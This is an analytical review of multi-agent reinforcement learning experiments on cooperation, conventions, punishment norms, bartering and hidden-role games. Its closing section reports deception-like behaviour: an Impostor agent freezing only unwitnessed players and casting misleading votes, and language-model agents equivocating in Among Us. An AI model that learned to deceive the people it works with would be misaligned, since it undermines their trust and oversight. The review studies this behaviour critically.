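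The researchers trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at random for each episode. In uniform populations, every agent had the same angle. In mixed populations, the angles varied around an average, with standard deviations from 5.6° to 11.3°. The table shows the average group return per episode. HarvestPatch is a version of Harvest in which a patch of apples dies if players pick it bare.

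| Population | Clean Up | HarvestPatch |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0° | −9.9 | 587.6 |
| Uniform, 45° | 1.1 | 665.9 |
| Uniform, 90° | 563.8 | 1,552.7 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 6.3 | 764.1 |
| Mixed, average 60° | 318.5 | 860.9 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,938.5 | 1,167.9 |

The best mixed populations earned more than three times as much in Clean Up as the uniform altruists, but less in HarvestPatch. McKee and colleagues attribute the advantage in Clean Up to uniform populations dividing the work too rigidly, with some agents always doing the prosocial work and others never doing it, whoever else was in the group. If 12 of the 30 agents were fixed cleaners, for example, nearly a third of random groups would contain fewer than two of them. Agents from mixed populations met more varied partners and learned more flexible policies.

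That account is plausible, but these averages don't isolate the effect of diversity. The most successful mixed populations averaged 75°, while the uniform altruists were all at 90°. That is an extreme preference, under which an agent is penalised for having any apples of its own while the others have some. A uniform population at 75° would be a fairer comparison. The table includes both mixed and uniform populations at 45°, and neither produced much in Clean Up.

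### People and agents when contributions are public

McKee and colleagues tested whether people would clean more if others could see who was doing the work. They divided 120 participants into 24 groups of five. Each group played seven two-minute episodes in an identifiable condition and seven in an anonymous one, and half of the groups played the anonymous episodes first. In the identifiable condition, every player had a different colour, and bars on the screen showed how much each person had recently cleaned. In the anonymous condition, the other players all looked alike, and participants saw only their own bar. Participants earned half a penny per point in both conditions.

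The researchers also trained 120 artificial agents for each condition and gave them a concern for reputation. With c for the agent's own recent cleaning and c̄ for the group's average, the extra reward was:

−α × max(c̄ − c, 0) − β × max(c − c̄, 0)

This has the same form as the envy and guilt terms, but it compares work instead of income. The weight α was between 2.4 and 3.0, and β between 0.16 and 0.20, so an agent mainly avoided cleaning less than the others.

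| Average per group and episode | People, identifiable | People, anonymous | Agents, identifiable | Agents, anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total return | 1,227 | 982 | 604 | 339 |
| Steps spent cleaning | 396 | 337 | 422 | 299 |

People and agents both cleaned more and earned more when contributions were public. Their absolute scores aren't comparable, because the people played longer episodes with faster apple growth and a more forgiving river. Anonymous groups of people cleaned only 15% less and earned 20% less, while the agents' earnings fell by 44%, so the model got the direction of the effect right but exaggerated its size. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a later account of the same experiment, overstates the human result when it concludes that anonymity "destroys" cooperation.

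It is also unclear what people were responding to. The identifiable condition let them recognise one another, but it also added a public record of everyone's work, shown as five bars. In the questionnaire, 94% said they had paid attention to the bars, and people reported more concern about what others thought of their cleaning in that condition (4.0 against 1.8 on a seven-point scale). Reputation is therefore a reasonable explanation, but the bars could also have helped by showing people when the river needed more work. Testing distinct colours without bars, or a single bar for the group average, would help to separate the two explanations.

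Hughes and colleagues argue that earlier models, including the one with envy and guilt, would not predict an effect of anonymity because their preferences don't depend on other agents' identities. The same is true of the reputation penalty, which uses only an agent's own cleaning and the group's average. Anonymity changed the agents' behaviour by giving them worse information about contributions. The 2021 version says that agents lost sight of contributions more than nine squares away, while the 2025 version says that the researchers added noise to the information. An agent with guilt might also cooperate less if its information about others' rewards were this poor.

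### Do built-in preferences assume the answer?

In all of these experiments, cooperation depended on giving agents a motive beyond collecting apples for themselves. A critic could object that the researchers built in the cooperation they wanted to explain. *Should I tear down this wall?* (2020) and *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) openly built it in by using agents with a direct motive to clean, because they were studying something else and needed groups that already cooperated.

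Guilt and reputation are less direct. The guilt penalty is zero if nobody eats, and the reputation penalty is zero if nobody cleans, so neither rewards a group for starting to clean. Giving agents a social preference also doesn't guarantee cooperation. Guilt helped little in Harvest, and populations of agents that wanted equal rewards earned almost nothing in Clean Up.

Hughes and colleagues add in the 2025 account that, after training, the reputation penalty is always small compared with the reward from apples. In their view, enjoyment is not why agents clean, and the penalty only nudges them during learning towards behaviour they would otherwise not discover. The published formula is hard to reconcile with this claim. An agent one unit below the group's average would lose about 2.7 points per step, while agents in the identifiable condition earned only about 0.12 points per step, so the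 penalty was far from small unless the software rescaled the contributions.

The reputation model also builds in a norm. The agents receive a measure of cleaning and a penalty for falling behind on it, so they never have to work out that cleaning deserves credit. Hughes and colleagues list this as a limitation. People in a real community may disagree about what counts as a fair contribution, and resolving that disagreement can be much of the difficulty.

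Hughes and colleagues describe some evidence on where such preferences might come from. Jane Wang and colleagues (2019) let evolution adjust agents' motives. Altruistic motives did not evolve when each agent's success depended on its own reward alone, but could evolve when the success of group members was linked. *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found a similar need for an added motive without a spatial environment. Reputation alone did not lead learners to cooperate, but reputation combined with an intrinsic reward could. The objection therefore holds against any claim that the Clean Up models explain why people care about fairness or reputation, but the models can still help to explain how people who do care organise the work.

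### Rotation, specialisation and local knowledge

A group in Clean Up can take turns cleaning, give each cleaner a stretch of river, or leave the job to specialists. A game in which each player chooses once how many tokens to contribute can't distinguish these arrangements.

McKee and colleagues measured turn-taking from the order in which players entered the river to clean. The score is 0 if one player takes every turn and 1 if there are always four other turns between a player's visits. Agents scored 0.75 in the identifiable condition and 0.56 in the anonymous one, while people scored 0.62 and 0.58. Groups with higher scores tended to earn more.

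If each new cleaner were a random member of the group, the average score would be about 0.59. The identifiable agents scored well above this, so they seem to have rotated. People scored barely above it, and their higher score in the identifiable condition could mean only that more of them shared the work, in no particular order. The researchers could test this by shuffling the order of visits within each episode and comparing the scores.

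There was little sign of territories. The measure McKee and colleagues used is, in effect, 1 divided by the average number of players who visited each river square that anyone used. People scored 0.36 when identifiable and 0.42 when anonymous, or roughly 2.8 and 2.4 visitors per square. The agents' scores also fell when contributions were public, from 0.58 to 0.42. Some of this drop is probably because more players went to the river, which makes overlap more likely.

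Hughes and colleagues suggest that turn-taking is easier to discover than territory. When a cleaner returns to the orchard, the others can see that the river will soon fill with waste and the apples will dwindle, so they learn when to leave. To learn territories, several players would first have to stay in separate areas by chance, which rarely happens when agents move at random. Like the explanations for Gathering and Wolfpack, this one depends on how easily agents can learn each behaviour. It is untested, and it fits the agents better than it fits people, who rarely took turns.

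Other agents have organised the work differently. In the 2018 experiments, two specialists did most of the cleaning. *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2019) trained one agent on its own reward alongside others that learned to imitate how much it cleaned. The first agent periodically went to the river to clean, and several imitators followed. It had a selfish reason to go, because its cleaning brought helpers.

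It is less clear whether people specialise in Clean Up. Some cleaned much more than others within an episode, but McKee and colleagues sorted them into cooperators and defectors separately for each episode, so their analysis doesn't show whether the same people kept doing the work. Players don't need a map to specialise or take turns, since they can do either in a repeated matrix game where one volunteer is enough. The map adds travel time, which makes long spells at the river more efficient than frequent changes. It also lets players see when someone leaves the river, which can prompt another player to take over.

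Clean Up also limits what players know about one another. In a public goods game, the experimenter decides what to reveal after each round. In Clean Up, a player at the river may see who else is cleaning but not who has stayed in the orchard. Part of the map was out of people's view on 94% of steps. In the anonymous condition, they had to rely on this partial view, while in the identifiable condition the bars showed everyone's work wherever they were. The experiment therefore shows that people clean more when everyone can see the record, but it doesn't show how well they could build reputations from what they saw nearby.

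## Allelopathic Harvest: conventions, punishment and norms

In Allelopathic Harvest, sixteen players eat berries from plants of three colours. A plant ripens faster the more plants share its colour, so everyone gets more berries if the whole field is one colour. But players have different favourite colours, and replanting takes time away from eating. The group therefore has to settle which colour to plant, in addition to who does the work, as in Clean Up. DeepMind's researchers have used this game, and a related foraging game with poisonous berries, to study how learning agents arrive at conventions and norms.

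### One colour or three

In Melting Pot's version, according to Leibo and colleagues, the chance that a plant ripens on a given step is 0.000005 times the number of plants of its colour. A player gets 2 points for a berry of its favourite colour and 1 point for any other berry. Players can change a plant's colour by firing a planting beam at it, and can zap other players.

The field has 348 plants. With 116 of each colour, each plant ripens with probability 0.00058 per step. If all 348 share one colour, the probability triples to 0.00174. The table shows the effect over a 2,000-step episode if half of the players prefer red, half prefer green, and all of them eat berries at random as soon as the berries ripen.

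| Field | Berries per player | Points for a player who prefers red | Points for a player who prefers green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal parts red, green and blue | 25 | 34 | 34 |
| Half red, half green | 38 | 57 | 57 |
| All red | 76 | 151 | 76 |
| All green | 76 | 76 | 151 |
| All blue | 76 | 76 | 76 |

A field entirely of a player's favourite colour is worth 4.5 times as much to that player as an even mix of the three colours, and a field entirely of another colour is worth 2.25 times as much. Every player therefore does better with an all-blue field than with the mix, even though blue is nobody's favourite.

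If each taste group acted as a single player choosing which colour to plant, the table would describe the coordination game Bach or Stravinsky. When both groups plant the same colour, red or green, the group that prefers it gets 151 and the other gets 76. When each plants its own favourite, both get 57. A matrix game can therefore represent the disagreement between the groups quite well.

A uniform field is also hard to change, even without punishment. If a player who prefers red recolours one plant in an all-green field, the field loses about 350 times as many points' worth of green berries as it gains in red ones, even at that player's own valuation. The player would have to turn 232 of the 348 plants red to be as well off as it was at the start.

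The two-group table leaves out the time it takes to plant. Suppose 58% of the field is already red and everybody prefers red. Recolouring one more plant adds about 0.0013 berries per step, shared among sixteen players. At a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the planter's share is worth about half a step of ordinary foraging, but planting takes at least one step. The gain to the whole group is worth about eight steps of foraging. Players who all prefer the same colour can therefore still leave the planting to one another.

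### How groups settle on a colour

*Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (Köster, McKee and colleagues, 2020) introduced the game in a larger form than Melting Pot's, with 24 players, five colours, 685 plants and episodes of 8,000 steps. Ripening also increased more steeply with the number of plants. The researchers wanted to know whether conventions could arise from habit. Game theorists often explain conventions by what people know about one another's knowledge and incentives, but these agents only repeated what had been rewarded before and didn't plan ahead.

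A convention counts as stronger the further the mix of colours in the field departs from the mix of players' tastes. If 11 of the 24 players prefer red and every player pursues their own favourite, about 46% of the plants should be red.

When the field started entirely yellow, agents learned not to replant or zap, even those that preferred other colours. When it started with equal numbers of all five colours, even a population that unanimously preferred yellow stopped replanting before the field was all yellow, because agents had no further incentive to plant the leading colour once it reached about 58% of the field. Köster and colleagues call this the free-rider problem. A population split into four equal groups with different favourites ate fewer berries. Its agents zapped more and replanted a great deal, often undoing one another's work. This is the start-up problem, in which players hold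 back or work towards different colours because no colour has enough support yet.

A large group with the same taste helped to overcome the start-up problem but did not guarantee success. In one long run with groups of 11, 5, 4 and 4 players, each group first planted its own favourite colour. The blue group, and then the yellow group, later learned to plant red, the largest group's colour, instead of their own. A minority of eight players facing a majority of sixteen could also shift the field towards its favourite colour when its reward for that berry was very high.

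Appearance also influenced the outcome, since with four equal groups the colour that the researchers made brightest on the screen became dominant. Köster and colleagues compare this to Schelling's focal points, options that people choose because they expect others to find them obvious. But these agents may have planted the bright colour only because their networks responded to it more strongly. The measure of convention can't distinguish these explanations, because a shared perceptual bias would also make the mix of planted colours differ from the mix the agents prefer.

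In another experiment, the researchers kept 12 networks and drew 24 players from them at random for each episode, so the majority's taste changed from one episode to the next. Agents could have done better by finding out which colour had the most support in each episode, but they did not learn to do this. Their conventions changed slowly over training and stayed fixed within an episode, as one would expect of habits. A repeated coordination game could show the same inertia if its learners were equally slow. In Allelopathic Harvest, agents must also work to plant and can undo each other's work.

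In all of these experiments, players are equally able to promote their favourite colour. *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) instead restricted half of the players in each of two taste groups to moving every second turn. The paper aimed to train fairer agents, however, so it doesn't show whose convention would win if some players were slower and nothing corrected for it.

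Conventions became stronger when Köster and colleagues disabled the beam, even though agents could use it to enforce a convention by discouraging the wrong kind of planting. A hit removed a player for 200 steps, and agents could use the beam just as well to drive off a rival.

### Why a useless taboo can help

Punishment helps only if agents punish the right players, which learning agents have to learn to do. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) suggest that this need for learning could explain why human societies enforce so many rules with no obvious benefit, such as taboos on harmless foods.

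In a separate foraging world, eight players, drawn from a population of twelve, collect berries worth 4 points each. Food is plentiful, so players have little reason to fight over it. One kind of berry is poisonous, and 100 steps after eating it, a player starts to earn only 1 point per berry. By then the player has usually eaten many other berries, so the cause is hard to identify.

Any player can fire a punishing beam, which costs the user 20 points and the target 35. The researchers compared three sets of rules:

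1. With no rules, punishing never pays.
2. With an important rule, a player who eats the poisonous berry changes colour in the eyes of the others. Punishing this marked player earns a net 15 points.
3. With an added "silly" rule, eating one particular harmless berry also marks a player, and the reward for punishing is the same.

An agent that fires at whoever is near gains points overall only if more than four in seven of the players it hits are marked. Each correct punishment lowers the group's total score by 20 points, and each mistaken one lowers it by 55. A player can't see its own mark, so it learns that it has broken a taboo only from how others treat it.

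Without rules, agents never learned to avoid the poison. With the important rule they did, and groups earned more reward even after subtracting the reward lost to punishment. Groups that also had the silly rule earned the most for part of the training. Their advantage over groups with only the important rule was statistically significant in three of ten training periods, and in two after correction for multiple tests. The silly rule therefore sped up learning but did not give groups a lasting advantage in reward.

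The researchers attribute this to practice at punishing. Chasing and hitting a marked player takes the same skill whichever taboo the player has broken, whereas avoiding a taboo berry requires learning to recognise that berry. A second taboo leads to more violations early on, which gives agents more practice at punishing. They then punish more quickly and reliably, which makes it easier to learn what to avoid.

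The order of events supports this. Agents first stopped zapping unmarked players, then punished marked players more often, and only then ate fewer taboo berries. Among the 15 populations with the important rule alone, those that punished more often early in training spent less time poisoned later (a correlation of −0.79). The correlation was weaker and not significant in populations that also had the silly rule (−0.39). When the researchers placed single agents in an empty room with one marked player, agents trained with the silly rule punished the player sooner.

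A direct test of the practice explanation would start with agents that already punish well. If the explanation is right, the silly rule should only lose these agents points. The experiment also made it easy for the skill to carry over, because the mark and the reward were identical for both taboos. If violations of the two taboos looked different, or if punishing one earned more than punishing the other, practice on the silly rule might help much less.

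### Norms from a public record of punishment

The researchers chose the taboo in the poison experiment. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) instead let taboos arise from the group's own behaviour. They returned to Allelopathic Harvest with sixteen players, half of whom preferred red and half green.

A player in their version takes on the colour of the berry it last planted and may turn grey when it eats, so the others can usually tell who has been planting and which colour. The beam reaches three squares ahead. The first hit freezes a player for 25 steps and leaves a mark. A second hit within 50 steps removes the player for 25 steps and takes away 10 points, the value of five favourite berries.

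In an early version, these visible signs unexpectedly led agents to keep recolouring plants so that others would not mistake them for free riders. The researchers then changed the rules so that a player was less likely to turn grey when one colour dominated the field and little planting was left to do.

Every agent also received a record of all zaps by all players, which the researchers compare to gossip or a shared database. It used the record as follows:

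1. Each time one player had another in range, the record showed what the first player saw and whether it fired. Firing counted as disapproval and holding fire as approval.
2. Each agent trained a classifier, a network that predicts from such a view whether the group would disapprove.
3. An agent that fired when its own classifier predicted disapproval received an extra 0.2 points. If it fired when the classifier predicted approval, it lost 0.4. It received nothing extra for holding fire.
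4. After an initial period, the classifier stopped learning, so the agent's idea of the norm stayed fixed.

Training gave zaps and non-zaps equal total weight, although zaps are much rarer. A prediction of disapproval therefore means that players in this situation get zapped more often than average, not that the group would probably punish them. So even a slight early tendency to zap grey players could become a rule that everyone has a reason to enforce, which fits the "bandwagon" effect that Vinitsky and colleagues report.

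In 20 runs, the leading colour filled more than half the field on average, and groups earned more than ordinary learners. The total number of zaps hardly changed, so the improvement must have come from how agents used the beam. This also helps to explain why groups in the 2020 experiments did better without a beam, because those agents had no motive to punish the same behaviour as one another.

Some groups settled on a bad norm of planting blue, which no one preferred, because they happened to plant blue early on and the classifier learned to classify that as approved. In principle, players in a matrix coordination game could also get stuck on an option that suits none of them. In Allelopathic Harvest, this outcome arose from the agents' own early wandering and zapping, and nobody had to specify a starting point for it.

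Vinitsky and colleagues tested parts of their design in a variant of Clean Up with two kinds of pollution, where a group does best by concentrating on one kind. When the classifier kept learning indefinitely, returns rose sharply and then fell. The researchers suggest that once agents had stopped misbehaving, the classifier received no new examples of misbehaviour and lost the ability to identify it. Agents that learned only from zaps they saw themselves did better than ordinary learners but not as well as agents with the full public record. Access to the full record is a generous assumption, since most players on a partly visible map would miss most punishments.

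### Compared with a punishment stage

In a matrix game's punishment stage, a fine always reaches its target, so a player only has to decide whom to fine and whether to give up some of its own payoff to do so. In these environments, a player has to notice the violation or its mark, get within range, turn and fire, which takes time it could spend eating berries. Modellers usually add errors to matrix games as random noise, but here players make errors because they haven't yet learned to aim or to tell a marked player from an unmarked one, and these errors become rarer with training.

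A theorist could reproduce the silly-rule result without a map by assuming that attempts to punish succeed more often with practice and that practice with one rule carries over to another. The result depends more on learning than on space. The spatial model contributed the idea that such practice might matter, which is easy to miss when agents can punish just by choosing to.

A zap carries no explanation, and experiments with people suggest that this matters. *Punish and Voice*, a public-goods experiment with separate conditions for punishment, messages and "sanctions", concludes that punishment enhances cooperation when it comes with a signal of the norm. This fits Janssen and colleagues' finding that fines without communication did not help people manage a commons. In Vinitsky and colleagues' experiment, the public record made up for some of the missing explanation, because an agent could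 compare many zaps and work out what they had in common.

People may learn in a similar way. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* examines whether people who watch others punish certain violations learn general rules about punishment and apply them to new violations. The agents in the poison experiment had to learn to punish from their own rewards rather than by watching others.

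### Habit, penalty or rule?

Whether these agents have norms depends on what one requires of a norm. Each study built in a different part of the answer.

| Study | Built in | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| Conventions, 2020 | Tastes, and faster ripening for common colours | Which colour to plant, and when to give up one's favourite |
| Taboos, 2022 | Which berries are taboo, the marks, and a reward for punishing marked players | How to punish, and what to avoid |
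| Public sanctions, 2021 | The classifier, the public record, and a reward for punishing in line with it | What the group punishes, and which colour it supports |

Köster and colleagues claimed only that their 2020 agents formed conventions, which is a better word here than "norms". The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, whose work they draw on, holds that people follow a convention because they expect others to follow it. The 2020 agents meet this condition only loosely, because they could not adjust to a new mix of players within an episode. Testing agents among unfamiliar players who follow a different convention, as Melting Pot does, checks this more directly.

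The taboo agents avoided taboo berries even when the researchers tested them alone in a room where nobody could punish them. An agent that was weighing the risk of punishment would have eaten the harmless taboo berry there. This looks like an internalised rule, but a habit carried over from training explains it just as well, since the agents did no learning in the room. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* suggests judging how far someone values a norm for its own sake by how much their compliance depends on outside rewards. If the agents went on training in a world without punishment and soon returned to eating the harmless berry, fear of the penalty would better explain why they had avoided it.

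Vinitsky and colleagues define norms as collective patterns of sanctioning, and by that definition their agents have norms. The content of the norm emerged from the group, but the motive to enforce it came from an extra reward that the experimenters added for punishing. Complying earned no extra reward, so agents still complied because being zapped lowered their returns. In the poison experiment, the motive to punish was also built in. Köster and colleagues acknowledge that they showed how agents learn to punish when punishing is rewarded, but not why it would be rewarded.

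Psychologists disagree about what else a norm requires. Cecilia Heyes distinguishes three kinds of normative behaviour: compliance, enforcement and commentary, meaning talk about what is acceptable. *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals* objects that if socially learned conformity were enough, fruit flies would have norms, because females copy one another's preference for males of a certain colour, which creates local traditions. If enforcement were also required, the flies would not have norms, but agents that can punish one another with a beam still could.

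Even if these agents don't understand what they are enforcing when they punish, that is a weak reason to deny that they have norms. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* argues that much human enforcement is also very simple. Familiar behaviour feels good to watch and unfamiliar behaviour feels bad, so people are less friendly to those who depart from what is usual. An agent that zaps whatever its group tends to zap is not so different.

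A stronger reason is that players can't comment on each other's behaviour. A person can say "I don't like that" or "that isn't allowed", and only the second appeals to a rule. A player has only the zapping beam to express either. Players in Allelopathic Harvest also zap one another to get at berries, and those attacks enter the public record as disapproval too. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that the first "norm" their classifiers picked up may have been something like zapping anyone who might compete for a berry in view.

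## Fruit Market and Hidden Agenda: trade and deception

Trade and deception are hard to describe with only "cooperate" and "defect". A trader has to decide what to produce, whom to approach and what price to ask, and a deceiver succeeds only if others believe something false. DeepMind researchers built a spatial environment for each. In Fruit Market, players grow, barter and eat fruit. In Hidden Agenda, one of five players secretly works against the rest. Agapiou and colleagues include versions of both in the enlarged Melting Pot suite.

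### Skills, tastes and offers

In *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022) designed Fruit Market so that trade benefits everyone. Five players are Apple Farmers and five are Banana Farmers. An Apple Farmer on a ripe apple tree picks two apples immediately, but on a banana tree it has a 5% chance per step of picking anything. It earns 8 points for eating a banana and 1 for eating an apple. Banana Farmers have the opposite skills and tastes. An Apple Farmer therefore needs 20 steps on average to pick two bananas, but it could pick two apples in one step and swap them for bananas.

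A player loses 0.25 points for each square it moves and 1 point for each step in water, so distant fruit isn't always worth fetching. A player that has not eaten for 30 steps loses 1 point per step until it eats.

To trade, a player chooses one of 18 offers, such as "give two apples for one banana", with up to three fruits on each side. The offer remains active as the player moves, and others within four squares can see it. Two offers are compatible if each player gives at least as much as the other asks for. When two players with compatible offers are within four squares of each other, the environment swaps their fruit, giving priority to the most generous offers.

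### Prices compared with an exchange economy

The closest simple model is an exchange economy, in which people start with some goods and trade at a single market price. Suppose Apple Farmers hold A apples and Banana Farmers hold B bananas. Given their tastes, an Apple Farmer gains from selling an apple for more than an eighth of a banana, and a Banana Farmer gains from buying one for less than eight bananas. At any price in between, both groups want to sell everything they have. All the apples are then traded for all the bananas, so an apple costs B/A bananas.

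Johanson and colleagues trained a new population of 16 agents for each setting, with about 800,000 episodes per agent. When apple and banana trees were equally common, the price settled at one banana per apple, as the model predicts. When apple trees were twice as common, the price settled at two bananas for three apples, or about 0.67 bananas per apple. The model predicts 0.5 if the harvest doubles with the number of trees, so the price fell, but by less than predicted. The rules did not force the price to fall, since every available price left both sides better off than eating their own produce.

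The researchers then varied the number of each kind of tree from one fifth to five times the usual number. Apples generally became cheaper when apple trees were more common and more expensive when banana trees were more common. Apple production changed little with the price, because Apple Farmers already picked nearly as many apples as they could.

Changes in taste had less effect. When Banana Farmers earned up to five times as much for eating apples, neither the price nor production rose. This surprised Johanson and colleagues, who had expected Banana Farmers to outbid one another. In the exchange economy model, however, Banana Farmers already sell all their bananas, so a stronger taste for apples can't raise the price unless they also harvest more. The model explains the effect of a weaker taste less well, because the price fell when the researchers cut the reward for apples to a half or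 a third.

The paper calls the supply and demand results "a partial success". In DeepMind's announcement, Johanson and colleagues say that agents "react appropriately to supply and demand changes". That is true of changes in the number of trees, but it overstates the results as a whole.

### Local prices and merchants

One Fruit Market experiment tested whether local prices would emerge, which can't happen in an exchange economy with one market price. It compared three versions of a map with an apple-rich region, a neutral region and a banana-rich region, each home to four players.

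| Map | Movement and trade between regions | Bananas per apple |
|---|---|---|
| No walls | Both possible | 1 everywhere |
| Thin walls | Trade only | 0.67 to 1 beside the apple-rich region, 1 to 1.5 beside the banana-rich region |
| Thick walls | Neither possible | 0.33 in the apple-rich region, 1 in the neutral region, 3 in the banana-rich region |

An economist could predict much of this pattern by linking three markets and adding a transport cost. Another experiment shows the effect of distance more directly. It added a stall to the original map that always bought and sold apples at three bananas each, and varied only the stall's position. When the stall was in the centre, every trade took place at its price. When it was far outside the orchard, players traded at that price near the stall but at one banana per apple everywhere else.

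With thin walls, players in the neutral region could trade with both neighbouring regions, but at first they sold only fruit they had grown. When the researchers cut the number of trees there to a quarter, five of the eight agents assigned to the region learned to buy fruit on one side and sell it on the other, one of them late in training. For example, an Apple Farmer could buy three apples for one banana at one border and sell two of them for three bananas at the other. It would gain two bananas and an apple, which are worth 17 points to it, and the 20-step round trip would subtract 5 points.

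The four agents that learned this early bought about half of the fruit they had available to sell. They earned 22% (Apple Farmers) and 32% (Banana Farmers) more than the other neutral-region agents with the same role. These figures come from a few agents in one population, so part of the advantage could be due to better learners discovering the trade sooner.

Merchants did not appear when the neutral region had at least half its usual trees. They also did not appear without walls, even when scarcity in the middle produced very different prices on the two sides. Players on that open map earned more than merchants earned with walls at the same level of scarcity, so they may not have gained by becoming merchants.

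The effect of limited sight is less clear. Agents learned to trade whether they could see offers and exchange fruit across one square or twenty, though more slowly at one. The researchers changed the viewing and trading distances together, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of seeing a partner from that of being able to reach one.

### How much the offer system supplied

Agents had to learn to grow fruit they did not want to eat, keep some of it, approach a partner and make an acceptable offer. The environment then matched the partners, set the quantities and swapped the fruit.

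The simultaneous swap removes a social dilemma. Suppose an Apple Farmer with one apple and a Banana Farmer with one banana each decide separately whether to hand over their fruit. They get 8 points each if both do and 1 each if neither does. A player that keeps its own fruit and receives the other's gets 9, and its partner gets nothing. These payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma. The automatic swap removes it because neither player can take fruit without giving some in return.

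Johanson and colleagues tested how much trade depended on this system and on other design choices.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Players can only drop fruit or give it away | Agents almost immediately stopped doing either |
| Offers must match exactly | Little or no trade in 4 of 14 settings, and less predictable prices |
| Players build up offers one fruit at a time | Trade in only 4 of 14 settings |
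| Players can also accept the best nearby offer | More trade, but one role made all the offers and got a better price |
| No hunger penalty | Virtually no trade |
| An older learning algorithm | No trade, and half of the agents never did better than starving |

The researchers think agents stopped giving fruit away because an agent that tries it early in training is unlikely to receive anything from a partner that hasn't learned to trade. Another possible reason is the temptation to keep both fruits. Returning any unrepaid gift would remove that temptation, and agents would still have to discover giving for themselves.

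Hunger helped agents discover trade because it gave them a reason to carry spare fruit, which they could then offer by chance. Without hunger, they ate fruit quickly and mostly grew the kind they liked. When agents could not grow their favourite fruit, trade emerged even without hunger, but more slowly.

The advantage of making offers does not seem to depend on a map. Johanson and colleagues compare it with results from *Emergent communication through negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018), in which agents divided a common pool of items without knowing each other's preferences. In that study, too, the side that settled on a strategy sooner was exploited.

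### Hidden roles and partial evidence

*Hidden Agenda* (Kopparapu, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2022) draws on the video game Among Us. Four Crewmates collect fuel cells from rooms near the corners of the map and carry them to the centre, up to two at a time. The fifth player, the Impostor, looks like the others but has a short-range beam that freezes a Crewmate for the rest of the game. Only the Impostor knows everyone's role. Each player has Melting Pot's usual limited view, which covers about a tenth of this map.

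Voting starts 200 steps after the last vote, or earlier if an active Crewmate sees the beam fire from outside its reach. The game moves the active players to a separate room for 25 steps, where they can vote for someone or abstain. At each step, they can see how everyone voted on the previous one. A player who has at least half of the active players' votes at the end goes to jail for the rest of the game. The Crewmates win by delivering enough fuel or jailing the Impostor, and the Impostor wins when only one Crewmate remains active. Each winner gains 4 points and each loser loses 4. There are also smaller rewards for handling fuel and freezing Crewmates.

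The nearest equivalent without a map is Mafia, a party game in which secret killers choose victims and everyone then debates and votes on whom to eliminate. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that players can't disprove one another's statements in Mafia, whereas the map in Among Us lets them check claims against what they have seen.

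In Hidden Agenda, a Crewmate with no evidence has a one in four chance of picking the Impostor. If it sees the beam fire but can't tell which of two players fired it, that chance rises to one in two. A theorist could add a noisy clue like this to Mafia, but on Hidden Agenda's map, players can also influence who gets the clue. The Impostor can do this by choosing when and where to attack, and Crewmates by staying near one another.

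### Three outcomes and a buddy system

Kopparapu and colleagues trained the same five agents together for a billion steps, with each agent always in the same role. Agents with their main design were also trained to predict from memory who the Impostor was. They were given the correct answer during training, but not during play.

In ten runs, the researchers gave agents extra information during training. The Impostor won mainly by freezing Crewmates in five of these runs, while the Crewmates won mainly by voting in three and mainly by delivering fuel in two. In all ten runs with a standard agent, which lacked this information, the Impostor came to dominate by freezing Crewmates. The variety of outcomes, and much of the Crewmates' success, therefore depended on the extra information. All the runs had the same rules and rewards, so a payoff table could not explain why they ended differently.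 The researchers suggest that whichever side fell behind lost too quickly to learn a counter-strategy.

Human players of Among Us often work in pairs, so that if the Impostor attacks one partner, the other can identify the attacker. To look for this pairing, the researchers analysed ten episodes from the outcome in which Crewmates won by delivering fuel. The Crewmates formed two pairs, and the partners in each pair stayed close together and tended to cast the same final vote.

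This is only suggestive evidence of partnership. The researchers paired the two closest Crewmates when they arranged the data, so one pair can look close even if everyone moves independently. Two players who have seen the same events may also vote alike without being allied. A better test would be whether a Crewmate changes its route to stay with its partner.

### Misleading behaviour and intention

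The evidence from Hidden Agenda suggests that reward can shape misleading behaviour, but it does not show that agents intend to deceive. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) defines one agent as deceiving another about a claim if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other holds a false belief about the claim, and the first agent does not believe the claim. The paper illustrates this with a signalling game that needs no map, in which a defender knows whether it is weak or strong and chooses whether to defend or retreat. A weak defender that chooses to defend may lead an attacker to think it is strong.

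Kopparapu and colleagues did not measure deception separately. They describe one episode in which the Impostor stayed close to the pink Crewmate and tried but failed to freeze it. The other players could not tell which of the two had fired and voted to jail the pink Crewmate. Their votes suggest a false belief, but the confusion came from a failed attack, so the episode is weak evidence that the Impostor meant to confuse them.

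The Impostor then failed to freeze the green Crewmate, who voted to jail it almost continuously in the next round. The Impostor voted first for green and later for blue. These votes could mislead other players, but the Impostor also benefits directly whenever a Crewmate is jailed, so it has a reason to cast them even if they mislead no one. When the purple Crewmate joined green, their two votes were enough to jail the Impostor, with four players active.

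Impostors also learned to freeze only isolated Crewmates, which hides the Impostors' identity from the others. Reward is enough to explain this, because an attack in front of a witness triggers a vote that may make the Impostor lose the game. Reward would also explain feints in the rock-paper-scissors environment, if agents learned them.

False claims are easier to identify in games where players talk, because researchers can compare what a player says with what happened. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski, 2026) analysed 1,100 games of Among Us between language-model agents and found that they mostly equivocated instead of lying outright, which rarely helped them win. *Lies We Can See* (2026) uses a three-dimensional version of the game in which agents can deceive with or without words. Players in Hidden Agenda cannot talk, so they can mislead only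 through movement and votes.

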